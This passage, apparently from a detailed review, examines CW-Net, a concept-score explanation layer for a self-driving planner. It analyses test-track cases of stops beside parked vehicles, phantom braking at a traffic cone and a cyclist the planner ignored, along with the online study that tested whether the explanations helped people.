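The classifier could also be at fault, even when the encoders' output contains everything it needs. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest two other possible causes of the poor cyclist results. The training data may have had too few cyclists, or the focal loss, an adjustment meant to stop common cases from outweighing rare ones in training, may not have worked.

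Some of the 729 false alarms could also be real cases that nobody had labelled. For nuPlan's scenario types, Motional's engineers cared more about getting each label right than about finding every case, and they may have labelled CW-Net's concepts the same way.

An engineer could separate these explanations by training a similar classifier directly on the scene description, before the encoders process it. If this classifier recognised pedestrians well but the one that uses the encoders' output did not, the encoders would be the likely cause. If both failed, the cause would more likely be the labels or the training. Kenny and colleagues do not report such a test.

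Their reply also explains missed cases better than false alarms, which make up most of CW-Net's errors. A false "close" score contributes to CW-Net's choice, but the original planner may not have made the same error, because the classifier is a new part with its own training. An engineer repairing the original planner would need to know whether the mistake came from the planner or the classifier.

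The reward layer can use extra detail hidden in the concept scores, as in the narrow-lane example, so the good driving also does not show that the scores mean what their names suggest.

### The same network on a test track and in a car park

Kenny and colleagues also compared one trained network's concept scores in a large car park with tight lanes and obstacles and on an open test track with long straights. They used only data recorded while the car was driving itself. If the concepts mean what their names suggest, the scores should reflect the differences between the two places.

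The researchers measured each difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. As the surroundings would suggest, "right" scored higher in the car park (0.46, the clearest difference), "straight" scored slightly higher on the track (0.16), and "close" scored slightly higher in the car park (0.17).

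Other results fit less well. Kenny and colleagues write that "left" was also higher in the car park, but it was actually 0.05 higher on the track. "Approaching stopped vehicle" was higher on the track (0.20), which they attribute to faults in the part of the planner that generates candidate paths. "Slow" was also higher on the track (0.15), even though the car drove faster there. They say this set has no "fast" concept, so "slow" simply meant that the car was moving, which a driver would be unlikely to guess from the screen.

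The network also had a strong bias towards "close" and "stopped". The plotted scores for "close" start at about 0.5 in both places, so a score of 60% shown to a driver would be low. Kenny and colleagues suspect that this bias is why the car tended to drive slowly in their tests, but they did not verify it. They had no record of which concepts applied at each moment, so the comparison only weakly supports the scores and cannot give an error rate.

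### Code, data and replication

Outsiders can check only part of these results. With the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues released the code for CW-Net's models, the data behind their plots and the answers from their online study. They also promised code for training a CW-Net on any task with labelled concepts. They withheld the trained networks, the concept-classification data, the videos and the underlying nuPlan results, citing data privacy and intellectual property. The code for training Motional's planner is not public either.

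Another group could train its own planner on nuPlan and add CW-Net to it, though it would have to label the concepts itself. Kenny and colleagues write that MIT and Motional would help. Such a study would test the method but could not reproduce the exact figures without Motional's planner. No independent group appears to have published such a study. The closest work is a study of simpler simulated tasks by Rountree and colleagues, including Julie Shah, who also co-wrote the CW-Net paper.

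## The car that stopped beside parked vehicles

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net into a real self-driving car to test whether concept scores would help a person in the car, which the simulations could not show. They observed how the driver interpreted the scores. In one of the three cases they describe, the car kept stopping beside parked vehicles, and the driver thought it was stopping for something else.

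### The car, the crew and the screen

All three cases took place on a closed course or a private lot, where the team could repeat a situation and vary it. The car was a Motional robotaxi, according to MIT News, and it carried an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher.

A screen showed a map with the objects the perception system had detected, the planned path in green, and the concept scores as percentages. The people in the car could therefore see the planner's input, its output, and a little of the processing in between. Without the scores, a driver might see a detected van and a green path ending beside it, but no indication of how the two were related.

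The screen showed only the scores for the path the planner had chosen. So a percentage could change either because the surroundings changed or because the planner switched to a different path through the same surroundings.

### Lab2Car

The planner did not send its path straight to the controller. The path first went through Lab2Car, software that Motional built so that researchers could try experimental planners on real cars. A planner that does well in simulation may still ask for a turn the car cannot make, or pass too close to a pedestrian. Making one planner roadworthy takes a lot of engineering, which is hard to justify before anyone knows how well it drives. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, describe a general solution that works with many kinds of planner. (Momchil Tomov co-wrote that paper too.)

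Lab2Car treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and turns it into a safer one in four steps:

1. It fits a smooth curve through the points of the sketch.
2. It works out where each obstacle lies relative to the curve, both how far along it and how far to the side.
3. It converts the obstacles into limits. An obstacle well to the side limits only how far sideways the car may go. An obstacle near the curve can also limit how far forward the car may go, so that the car has to stop short of it.
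4. It computes a new path that respects the limits, suits the car's steering and acceleration, and follows the planner's intended speeds where it can.

The last step uses model predictive control, a standard technique that calculates the best series of small changes in steering and acceleration for the next few seconds, then repeats the calculation as the scene changes.

Engineers can make the limits stricter or looser. In the "stay-behind" setting, the limits must always leave room for the car to remain where it is now:

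p_lower(t) < p_rear(0) < p_front(0) < p_upper(t), for every future moment t

Here p is distance along the curve, p_rear(0) and p_front(0) are the current positions of the car's bumpers, and p_lower and p_upper are the limits. The "stay-ahead" setting replaces the current positions with the planned ones, p_rear(t) and p_front(t). Suppose a pedestrian will step onto the curve 20 metres ahead in four seconds. The car waits under stay-behind, but under stay-ahead it may go first if the planner's path would have taken it well past that point by then.

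A looser setting, "map", keeps the car on the drivable surface but ignores other road users. Heim and colleagues compared the settings on 1,602 simulated scenes, each 30 seconds long, using the UrbanDriver planner:

| Setting | Front collisions per 100 scenes | Average distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 6.3 | 214 m |
| Stay-behind | 1.0 | 112 m |
| Stay-ahead | 0.8 | 136 m |

On a private track, the safety driver had to take over twice to prevent a collision when the car used the map setting, and never when it used the two stricter ones. But the stricter settings cut the distance the car covered by a third or more.

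Heim and colleagues compare Lab2Car to training wheels and warn that it can mask a planner's unsafe behaviour. A poor planner may look competent on the road because Lab2Car keeps stopping the car in time. They suggest looking for differences between the planner's sketch and the final path, and replaying the recorded drive in simulation with other settings. When a car with Lab2Car stops, the planner may have chosen to stop, or Lab2Car may have stopped the car even though the planner's path continued.

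### The driver's guess and the test

The account of the parked vehicles comes from the 2024 preprint. MIT News and Tomov, writing about the *Nature* article, describe other cases.

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. This was a sensible guess, since such zones are meant for stopping and a planner trained on human driving could easily have learned to slow down for them.

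The screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", which suggested that the car had stopped because of the parked vehicles next to it. If so, the driver would need to expect stops beside parked vehicles on any road, but not at an empty pickup zone. A driver who blames the zone will be ready for a stop at every pickup zone, even an empty one, and will be caught off guard if the car stops beside a parked van on an ordinary stretch of road.

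To find out, the driver manually drove the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving mode back on. The "close" score fell and the car drove on. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the nearby vehicles had kept the car stopped and that the driver's first explanation was wrong.

They also checked the score against the car's speed across their tests, by fitting a straight line to the two. Such a line has the form

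c = α − βv

where c is the "close" score and v is the speed. The intercept, α, is the score that the line assigns to a car standing still. If α were 0.8 (an invented figure), a score of 0.8 or more would go with a stationary car, and a drop below 0.8 would go with a car that is moving. Kenny and colleagues report that the intercept accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this case.

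That check is useful because it makes it less likely that the score just happened to be high when somebody looked at the screen. But it is only weak evidence of cause. People drive slowly near other vehicles, so a closeness score should correlate with low speed even if it has nothing to do with a particular stop.

The influence could also run the other way, with the planner's decision to stop raising the "close" score. The classifier works from numbers that describe the chosen path as well as the scene. In ordinary traffic, stationary cars are often close to other cars, as in a queue, so a classifier trained on such scenes might learn to give a higher "close" score to any path that stays put. The score would still track the speed very well.

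### What else the move changed

Moving the car gives better evidence than the fitted line, because the driver changed something and saw what followed. But the move changed several things at once: the car's distance from the vehicles, its position relative to the zone, and probably the planner's set of candidate paths. It also restarted self-driving mode.

The restart could matter because this planner was poor at setting off from rest, even in simulation. Heim and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the problem with UrbanDriver on their test track. After stopping, it repeatedly got stuck producing paths that went nowhere, for reasons unrelated to Lab2Car. If the planner in the CW-Net car got stuck similarly, restarting it might have freed it wherever the driver had put the car. That would explain why the car stayed where it was, but not why it kept stopping at that spot.

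It is harder to rule out that Lab2Car caused the stop. Under Lab2Car, a parked vehicle near the planned curve can limit how far forward the car may go. The car would then stop beside the vehicles, and the "close" score would be high because they were nearby. Once the driver had moved the car away, the vehicles would limit only its sideways movement, the score would fall, and the car would drive on. This sequence would match the one Kenny and colleagues describe, even though the planner had never chosen to stop.

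The green path on the screen might have shown whether the planner or Lab2Car caused the stop, since the path would have continued past the vehicles if the planner had not chosen to stop. The team could see that path and attribute the stop to the planner, which is some evidence that the planner caused it. Comparing the planner's recorded path with Lab2Car's final one would settle the question.

Other tests at the same spot could have ruled out some of the possible causes:

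| Possible cause of the stop | Driver moves the car away from the vehicles | Someone removes the vehicles and the car stays put | Driver restarts self-driving mode in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner reacts to the vehicles | Drives on | Drives on | Stays |
| Lab2Car's limits around the vehicles | Drives on | Drives on | Stays |
| The planner is stuck after stopping | May drive on | Stays | May drive on |
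| The planner reacts to the zone | Stays, if the zone is still just ahead | Stays | Stays |

The driver's test is evidence that the zone did not cause the stop, provided the car was still just short of the zone. It does not distinguish between the other three possible causes. Removing the vehicles would have freed the stuck planner, but no rearrangement of them can show whether the planner or Lab2Car was responsible, because both respond to the same obstacles.

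Which program made the car stop matters more to an engineer, who has to decide which one to repair, than to a safety driver, who wants to know where the car will stop next. For the driver, "beside parked vehicles" is a good answer whichever program is responsible.

### How much the "close" score adds

In the 2024 validation data, only about one in ten of the classifier's "close" flags was correct. The score may still have been right here, since there really were vehicles beside the car. But a classifier with so many false alarms might well have shown a high score at this spot whatever had stopped the car, so the high score alone is weak evidence of why the car stopped.

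The fall in the score is more informative because it followed a real change in distance. But a driver couldn't judge whether a drop from, say, 95% to 65% was large without knowing how strongly the network was biased towards "close".

The screen also gave the driver no way to compare the two explanations. Each of the preprint's two concept sets includes only one of the relevant concepts, either "close to another vehicle" or the pickup and drop-off zone. The screen therefore showed a percentage for the vehicles but none for the zone, which could make the vehicles look like the better explanation even if the planner was responding to both. Because the zone had no score, rather than a low one, its absence from the screen was not a reason to drop that explanation.

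### An explanation that played no part in the decision

According to a footnote in the preprint, the car was running the parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drives and the concepts are only for display. The classifier converted the planner's internal numbers into percentages for the screen, while the original reward layer used those same numbers to rank the paths. The "close" score never reached the reward layer, so the car would still have stopped if an engineer had set that score to zero.

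The explanation was therefore not causally faithful in Kenny and colleagues' sense of the term. They write that the scores indicated the planner had stopped because it detected that it was close to another vehicle, but the parallel version can't support that causal claim. A high score suggests, at most, that the planner's internal numbers contained some information about the nearby vehicles, which the planner may or may not have used.

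In the main version of CW-Net, the design guarantees that the concept scores determine the planner's choice. Here, the only evidence about cause is the driver's test. The test makes it likely that something about the car's position beside the vehicles was stopping it, which is enough to correct the driver's guess about the zone. It gives weaker support to the claim that the planner stopped because it registered the vehicles as close.

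Running the main version at the same spot would have allowed a more direct test. An engineer could have lowered the "close" score by hand for every candidate path, leaving the car and the other vehicles where they were. If the planner had then chosen to drive on, that would have shown that the score was a cause of its decision to stop. The result would apply only to the planner with CW-Net built in. The original planner, which was driving on the day, makes the same choice about 94 to 95% of the time, so it probably stopped for the same reason, but an engineer would have to check.

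## The car that braked at a traffic cone

To test the driver's guess about the pickup zone, the team had to move the car, which changed several things at once. In the second road case, the suspected cause was a traffic cone, which someone could remove.

The car reliably stopped next to the cone, and the safety driver reasonably guessed that the cone was the cause. Research at the University of California, Irvine, found that ordinary roadside objects, including boxes, bicycles and traffic cones, could make a driverless vehicle halt abruptly (UCI News, 2022).

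The concept scores suggested a cause other than the cone. Kenny and colleagues report that the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) peaked just before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped at the same place.

### How alike the two stops were

Kenny and colleagues also compared the two runs' curves of the ASV score and the car's speed over time. The distances between the curves with and without the cone were 1.12 and 1.6, versus more than 200 for random events.

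A distance of this kind is zero when two curves are identical and grows as they separate. In an invented example, the car's speed, measured once a second, is 5, 4, 2 and 0 metres per second with the cone, and 5, 4, 3 and 0 without it. Adding up the gaps gives a distance of 1. A car that kept going at 5 metres per second would be at a distance of 9 from the run with the cone.

Simple addition can mislead if one run starts slightly later than the other. If the car made the same stop one second late, the four readings would be 5, 5, 4 and 2, and the distance from the first run would be 5. Dynamic time warping, a common method for comparing curves, deals with this by stretching or compressing them in time until they line up as well as possible.

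A distance of 1.12 means little by itself, because its size depends on the units and the number of readings. The random events give a sense of scale, but comparing against them is a weak test. The car may be cruising or turning in a random stretch of driving, so almost any two gentle stops would look more alike. Comparing the two runs with stops at other places, and with repeat runs in which the cone stayed where it was, would be more informative.

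### What removing the cone shows

The car still stopped without the cone, so the driver's theory that the cone caused the stops was wrong.

The cone probably contributed very little to the first stop, because the ASV score and the way the car slowed down stayed nearly the same once the cone was gone. If the car had stopped for the cone the first time and for something else the second time, the score or the braking would probably have changed at least a little.

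The test also rules out that Lab2Car stopped the car short of an obstacle, an explanation that remained open for the parked vehicles. Any limits Lab2Car had placed around the cone disappeared with the cone, so they cannot explain the second stop.

The cone was unnecessary for this stop, but a cone somewhere else might still make the car brake, so the driver should not conclude that the planner ignores cones. The team could check by putting a cone on a stretch of track where the car normally drives through without stopping.

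The evidence for the stopped-vehicle theory is less direct. With the cone gone, the car still stopped and the ASV score did not fall. If the score had fallen, it would have looked irrelevant, so the result gives the theory some support. But the lane width, the map, the route and the planner's candidate paths also stayed the same between the two runs, and any of them could have produced the same stop in the same place.

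The timing of the peak also has more than one possible explanation. The ASV score may have peaked just before the stop because it made the planner choose to stop. But the choice to stop could instead have raised the score, as could also be true of the "close" score beside the parked vehicles, because a path that brakes to a halt might get a high ASV score whatever the reason for braking.

Only one in five of the classifier's ASV flags was correct in the validation data, so a high score on an empty stretch of track is unsurprising. The car must sometimes keep driving despite a high score, because otherwise CW-Net would have made much less progress in simulation.

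### Changing the score instead of the road

A stronger test would leave the track alone and change the ASV score. This is a standard technique for networks that decide through named concepts: a person overwrites the value of one concept, and the rest of the network recalculates its answer. An engineer could do this at a desk, with a recording of the run:

1. Load the scene from just before the car braked, let the planner score its candidate paths, and check that a stopping path comes first, as it did on the track.
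2. Lower the ASV score for every candidate, say from 0.8 to 0.1, and leave the other concept scores alone.
3. Let the reward layer recalculate, and see which path now comes first.
4. Do the same with each of the other concepts, to find out whether ASV matters more than they do.

If a path that drives on ranks first in step 3, the high ASV score was a cause of the stop. If a stopping path still ranks first, the high score was not necessary for the stop, and the engineer should look at the other scores and the candidate paths.

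Changing a single score can create a combination of scores that never occurred in training, which may make the reward layer's output unreliable. Rountree and colleagues reduced this risk in their simulated flying and driving tasks by taking scores from a similar moment instead of inventing them.

Kenny and colleagues report no such test in the 2024 preprint, and Tomov, MIT News and The Rundown do not mention one in their accounts of the *Nature* article.

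The test would work only with the main version of CW-Net. With the parallel version, an engineer would have to alter the original planner's internal numbers until the ASV score fell, then see whether the planner would still stop the car.

Even a successful test would not show what raised the score. An engineer could look for the cause by deleting or moving one item at a time in the planner's description of the scene, such as a parked car or a piece of the map, and recalculating the ASV score each time. Removing the cone on the track was one such deletion. If, for example, the score fell sharply when the engineer straightened a bend in the map, the network had probably mistaken the bend for a stopped vehicle.

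### False about the road, true about the planner

Tomov thinks the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. If he is right, "approaching stopped vehicle" accurately described the planner's decision, even though there was no stopped vehicle on the road. The driver attributed the stop to a traffic cone, which really was beside the car, but the decision to stop did not depend on it.

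A label can be wrong about the road and still explain the decision, because the classifier works only from the encoders' output. If the shape of the lane at this spot produces numbers like those from scenes with a stopped vehicle, the score will be high even though the lane is empty. In the main version of CW-Net, the reward layer can't distinguish a real vehicle from a false match, so it may favour stopping in both cases.

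Perception can also make this kind of mistake, by listing a vehicle that isn't there. The people in the car could tell whether it had, because the map on their screen showed the objects that perception had detected. If the map showed no vehicle ahead while the ASV score was high, the mistake arose after perception, in the planner or the classifier.

A false label can still help a driver who treats it as information about the planner. When the ASV score is high, that driver will expect the car to stop for no good reason and can prepare to take over. But a driver who treats the score as information about the road may search for a vehicle that isn't there, or assume the car has detected something they missed and let it brake. The Rundown warns against this second reading, noting that a readable label "does not establish what is actually happening on the road".

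"Hallucinating" may also be too strong a word. It implies that something inside the planner represented a vehicle, but the evidence shows only that the ASV score, which is named after stopped vehicles, was high. CW-Net's training rewards it for copying the original planner, and a concept score can pick up extra information that helps it do so. The ASV score might have been high because this stretch of track resembled places where the original planner tends to stop. In that case, the score could have determined the decision even though its name described it badly.

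### The fourth situation

Kenny and colleagues mention a fourth situation in the preprint, separate from their three road cases. The car braked for an obstacle that was not there, and the ASV concept was active, much as it had been at the cone. But this time the fault was in the trajectory generator.

CW-Net can only rank the paths that the generator gives it. Suppose every path that continues down the lane also swerves towards the kerb. The reward layer may then rank a stopping path first because it is the least bad option. The screen shows the concept scores for that path, and the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) may be high partly because the path brakes to a halt. A driver who saw an unexpected stop and a high ASV score would naturally conclude that the planner had mistaken something for a vehicle. An engineer who acted on that conclusion might spend weeks retraining the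 classifier, while the generator kept producing the same bad paths.

Kenny and colleagues also blame the generator fault for ASV scores being oddly higher on the open test track than in the car park. High ASV scores therefore accompanied a generator fault in two separate parts of their data.

That weakens the usual reading of the cone case, in which the concept and the symptom were the same. The planner's recorded candidate paths could show whether the ranking or the generator was at fault, but removing the cone could not, because neither depended on it. If the candidates included a good path past the spot where the cone had stood, and the planner ranked a stopping path above it, the fault was in the ranking. If they included no good path, the fault was in the generator. The driver could not check this from the seat, because the screen showed only the path the planner had chosen.

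The fourth situation is relevant, although one could reasonably argue for leaving it out because CW-Net was never meant to explain how the planner generates its candidates. People who see a high score on the screen do not know in advance which part of the planner has failed. They can treat a rising ASV score as a warning that the car may be about to stop, but they need to know what the alternatives were before they can treat it as the cause.

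The same question could arise with Motional's next-generation planner, which the company describes as a scene encoder, a generator and a ranker. An engineer investigating an unexpected stop would still have to find out whether the ranker chose badly or the generator produced no good options.

### What is known of the repair

Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but does not say what they changed or whether the car then drove past the spot without stopping. MIT News does not mention the cone case, although it quotes Kenny as saying engineers could use the concept data to improve a system.

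The details would be useful because a successful repair is evidence about the cause. If the stops ended after engineers retrained only the part that ranks the paths, the ranking was probably at fault. If engineers repaired the generator instead, the cone case would look like another example of the fourth situation. They might also have replaced the whole experimental planner with a newer one, which could have ended the stops without showing why they happened.

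The effect of the repair also depends on which network the researchers changed. Retraining only the concept classifier and the new reward layer might stop CW-Net from braking at that spot, but the original planner would be unchanged and could still brake there when it drove without CW-Net.

### Phantom braking on public roads

MIT News gives phantom braking as an example of a decision that scientists and safety drivers may not understand. It is mainly a puzzle on a test track, but it can be dangerous on a public road, mostly because the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

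Cars that people drive themselves can also brake for a false alarm if they have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car's sensors indicate an imminent crash. The United States is making this equipment mandatory, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has moved to give manufacturers more time (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

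In 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of complaints that Tesla vehicles braked unexpectedly. It closed the evaluation, which covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A low demonstrated hazard is a judgement about how much danger the braking caused. A regulator can reach it without knowing why the software braked in each case, and the cars may still have braked without good reason at times. The Tesla evaluation also provides little evidence about Motional's planner, which is different software and may have braked for different reasons.

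## The cyclist that the planner ignored

Anyone in the car could see that it had no good reason to stop at the traffic cone. In the third road case, however, the car seemed to behave correctly, stopping every time it approached a cyclist on the closed course. The safety driver naturally assumed that it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist.

Kenny and colleagues report that the on-screen percentage for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began later tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system stopped the car.

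Slowing down made sense even before anyone knew the cause, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed braking of up to 5 metres per second squared in their candidate paths. At that rate, a car needs 10 metres to stop from 36 km/h but only 2.5 metres from 18 km/h. Still, this was one experienced driver's reaction, and a careful driver might have slowed down near a cyclist anyway.

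### Where the fault was

The published accounts describe the fault differently. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", which sounds as if the car never registered the cyclist. Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly but that the planner did not base its decisions on the cyclist. These statements are compatible because MIT News counts the processing of sensor data as part of the planner. Kenny and colleagues give the most exact account, which is that perception had detected the cyclist but the planner had no way to take the cyclist as input.

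So perception and the backup both worked. The fault was in the input that engineers had set up the planner to receive. The planner's first part, the scene encoder, turned the scene into numbers that left out the cyclist, and every later step used those numbers. A path straight into the cyclist could therefore score as well as it would have on an empty road.

The planner's basic design did not require it to ignore cyclists. The 2022 version received the type, position, size and speed of each bicyclist, car and pedestrian. It also had a safety filter that should have removed the paths the planner chose here, if the filter had received the cyclist's position. The planner in the CW-Net test therefore probably had no such filter, or had one that also left out cyclists.

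The accounts also differ on how much the screen showed. According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations revealed that the planner was misconfigured and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. A percentage below 1% can't show either of those things, but it was a reason to investigate, and the investigation found the fault. Tomov writes that the driver became more cautious on seeing the display, and that "follow-up analyses" then identified the backup as the reason for the braking. The Rundown gives the same order of events.

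Neither MIT News nor Tomov names the backup. MIT News describes an emergency procedure that braked when the car got too close, which sounds more like a separate emergency brake than Lab2Car. Lab2Car can also make the car stop short of an obstacle, but it plans several seconds ahead and would normally start slowing the car earlier. An engineer would need to know which it was to look in the right log.

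### Why a score below 1% is ambiguous

The driver could see the cyclist, so the low score did not mean that the road was clear. It could still have had at least three causes:

- The planner had no information about the cyclist.
- The planner had the information, but the concept classifier failed to recognise it.
- The car stopped too far away for the concept to apply. If "close to cyclist" meant within 3 metres, as "close" did for vehicles, a car that stopped 4 metres away should have had a low score.

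The score on the screen could not show whether the classifier lacked information about cyclists or had seen too few examples to learn to use it. Cyclists are rare in most driving data, so "no cyclist" is nearly always the right answer. A classifier without the information will tend to give a low score everywhere, and one with too few examples may do the same.

The team checked the planner's inputs and found none for cyclists, which explained the low score without a failure of the classifier. The dangerous paths were further evidence that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. If it had been responding to the cyclist and only the display had been wrong, it should have chosen a path that stopped short or went around.

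An engineer without access to the planner's configuration could find the answer with a recorded scene. The test is to run the planner twice, once with the cyclist in the scene description and once without, and compare the internal numbers as well as the final choice. With no input for cyclists, the scene encoder H must give exactly the same output both times:

H(scene with cyclist) = H(scene without cyclist)

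Every concept score and every reward would then be identical too. The other two causes would give different results:

| Cause of the low score | Encoders' output when the engineer adds the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" score |
|---|---|---|
| The planner has no input for cyclists | Stays exactly the same | Stays exactly the same |
| The classifier fails to recognise the cyclist | Changes | Stays low, even with the cyclist very close |
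| The car is too far away for the concept to apply | Changes | Rises when the engineer moves the cyclist closer |

How much the ambiguity matters to a driver depends on which version of CW-Net is running. In the parallel version, the classifier's output goes only to the screen, so a failure to recognise cyclists could cause a false alarm about a planner that was responding to them correctly. In the main version, the planner can use only what the classifier passes on. If the classifier fails, the car loses most of its ability to respond to the cyclist, even if the original planner would have stopped. Kenny and colleagues mention the parallel version only for the parked vehicles, so the cyclist test presumably used the main one. In that case, the driver was right to be cautious whether the planner or the classifier was at fault.

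### Too few cyclists in the training data

The missing input is not the only cause that Kenny and colleagues suggest for the poor cyclist results. They also mention too few examples of cyclists and an ineffective focal loss. In Phan-Minh and colleagues' version, focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss for each example by

(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. An easy example with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its weight, while a hard one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Easy scenes without cyclists should therefore count for little.

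Both suggestions are reasonable for a rare concept, but neither could have made much difference while the input was missing. If two scenes differ only in that one has a cyclist, the classifier receives the same numbers for both, and no amount of training can teach it to separate them. At best it could learn indirect clues, such as the kinds of street where cyclists are common. (In the validation data it flagged 42% of the scenes with a nearby cyclist, but almost all its flags were wrong, so even that may have been chance.)

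The missing input is enough to explain both the low score and the dangerous paths. A shortage of examples would explain the score more easily than the paths, because the original planner's choices do not depend on how well a concept classifier is later trained. The shortage could still be a problem if engineers added the missing input, because they would need enough recordings of people driving near cyclists to retrain the planner to use it.

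### How a working backup hides a broken planner

If the team had recorded only whether the car stopped for the cyclist, the planner would have seemed to work every time. A better backup system makes it harder to notice from outside the car that the planner has ignored a cyclist.

The fault still matters, because it leaves only the backup to stop the car for a cyclist. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a working planner fails to stop for a cyclist once in 100 encounters and the backup also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, a car with both working hits a cyclist once in 10,000 encounters, while a car whose planner always fails hits one once in 100. Real failures are often not independent, but even with a gap this large, a few dozen successful stops on a test track would not be enough to tell the two cars apart.

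The track tests of UrbanDriver with Lab2Car had the same effect. The safety driver took over twice under the "map" setting. Heim and colleagues replayed the recordings in simulation and confirmed that the planner's path would have led to a collision with the vehicle ahead. With a stricter setting, the car stopped safely behind that vehicle. Both sets of runs used the same planner, so a person who watched only the second set would have had no reason to worry about it.

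*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety layers for autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which researchers created such a fault on purpose. In a driving simulator, they hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driving system, and the car collided in every run. When they added a separate safety layer, the car braked. Each run ended when the car stopped, so a count of collisions would not have shown that the learned system was still failing.

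The researchers also tried passing the safety layer's information to a planner so it could change its path earlier. The car then completed its route in a significant fraction of runs. A similar link might have helped Motional's test car, whose backup evidently responded to the cyclist when the planner could not. But the planner lacked the input it would have needed to receive the information.

### Finding the fault without CW-Net

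A test team can look for faults like this with records that most test cars could keep:

1. **Every intervention by the backup**, with the object that triggered it and the planner's path at that moment. The team should sort these by type of object. A backup that causes 2% of all stops may seem unremarkable until the log shows that it causes every stop for a cyclist.
2. **The difference between the planner's path and the path the car followed**, the comparison that Heim and colleagues recommend for Lab2Car.
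3. **Any overlap between the planner's path and an object that perception has detected.** A simple program can check this for every moment of a drive, including moments when the backup did not act.
4. **What the car would have done without help.** The team can replay the drive in simulation with the backup switched off. It can also vary the encounter. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes how the robotaxi company stages difficult scenarios, some with cyclists, on a closed course and then creates variations of them in simulation.

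Phan-Minh and colleagues reported that, in simulation, their 2022 planner had a collision rate of 0.1% with its safety filter and 0.3% without it. The 0.3% rate describes the learned part of the planner.

Engineers can also test a planner before it meets a real cyclist, by adding imaginary objects to the scene. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use this technique to decide which parts of a camera image a car should examine in high resolution. They place a hypothetical object at many positions and record where it would change the planner's action:

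Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S) }

Here S is the scene, π(S) is the action the planner chooses in it, and oₓ is an imaginary object with position and speed x. Z(S) is the set of positions and speeds at which the object would change that action. For the planner in the CW-Net test, this set would have been empty for a cyclist, even one directly in front of the car, while a stopped vehicle in the same place should have changed the chosen path.

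The technique can mislead when the planner is already braking as hard as it can. A new obstacle cannot make it brake harder, so the set is empty even for a planner that works. Starting from a scene in which the car would otherwise drive on avoids this problem. Removing a real cyclist from a recording can also mislead. If a van beside the cyclist is reason enough to stop, the planner will stop with or without the cyclist.

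A change of path also doesn't prove that the planner is safe. In *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into recorded scenes, some planners kept almost the same path and drove into the danger area. Others reacted but turned the wrong way or moved too little. The nearly unchanged paths resemble Motional's cyclist case, although a planner can also receive information about a hazard and fail to act on it.

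### What the concept score adds

These methods mostly help engineers before or after a drive. The concept score was on the screen while the cyclist was still ahead, when the driver could still act. It could also reveal a fault that didn't appear in the intervention log. If a cyclist rode well to one side, the planner's path might miss them by luck and the backup would have no reason to brake, but the score could still be suspiciously low as the car passed.

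An attentive driver might also have noticed on the screen's map that the green line of the planned path ran through the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues' account does not separate the effect of the concept score from what a driver could have learned from the map and path alone. A percentage may be quicker to check than the position of a line, but the driver has to notice that it has not risen, which is easier to miss than a sudden high number.

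The driver also needs a percentage for cyclists to check, and only one of CW-Net's two concept sets included them. With the other set, the screen would have shown nothing about the cyclist. The same planner would still have chosen the same kind of dangerous path, and the car would still have stopped, reassuring the driver.

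## Online studies of whether explanations help people predict the car

The road cases show how an experienced safety driver reacted to the concept scores. Another driver might have overlooked the score for cyclists or not blamed the cone. To test whether the explanations would change other people's minds too, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study of the three cases with 120 people, reported in the 2024 preprint. In two later studies, which accompany the *Nature* article, people predicted what the car would do.

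### How 120 people judged the driver's theories

Participants watched videos of the car stopping beside the parked vehicles, at the cone and for the cyclist, and learned the driver's initial theory about each stop. One group also received CW-Net's explanation, while the control group read that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Everyone then rated their agreement with the driver's theory from 1 to 7, with 7 the strongest agreement. All three theories were wrong, so lower ratings were better.

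Kenny and colleagues included the control sentence to balance cognitive load, so that both groups had something to read and think about. The study was meant to confirm the road results statistically. On the road, the explanations had led the driver to give up a particular theory, so the online question measured whether people in the driver's position would give it up too.

CW-Net's explanations moved people from clear agreement with the driver to mild doubt. The average rating was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the group that saw the explanations, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

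### How large the difference is

The preprint expresses the difference as Cohen's d, the measure that Kenny and colleagues also used to compare the car park with the test track:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each group's ratings vary. The standard deviation was 0.89 in the control group and 1.63 in the explanation group. Their squares are 0.79 and 2.66, which average 1.72, and the square root of that is 1.31. The averages differ by 5.46 − 3.37 = 2.09, so d is 2.09 / 1.31, or about 1.59. Kenny and colleagues report 1.58, and rounding can account for the difference.

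By convention, a d of 0.8 is already a large effect. d is easier to understand when converted to the chance that a random person from the control group agrees more with the wrong theory than a random person from the other group. The percentages below assume that the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a seven-point scale.

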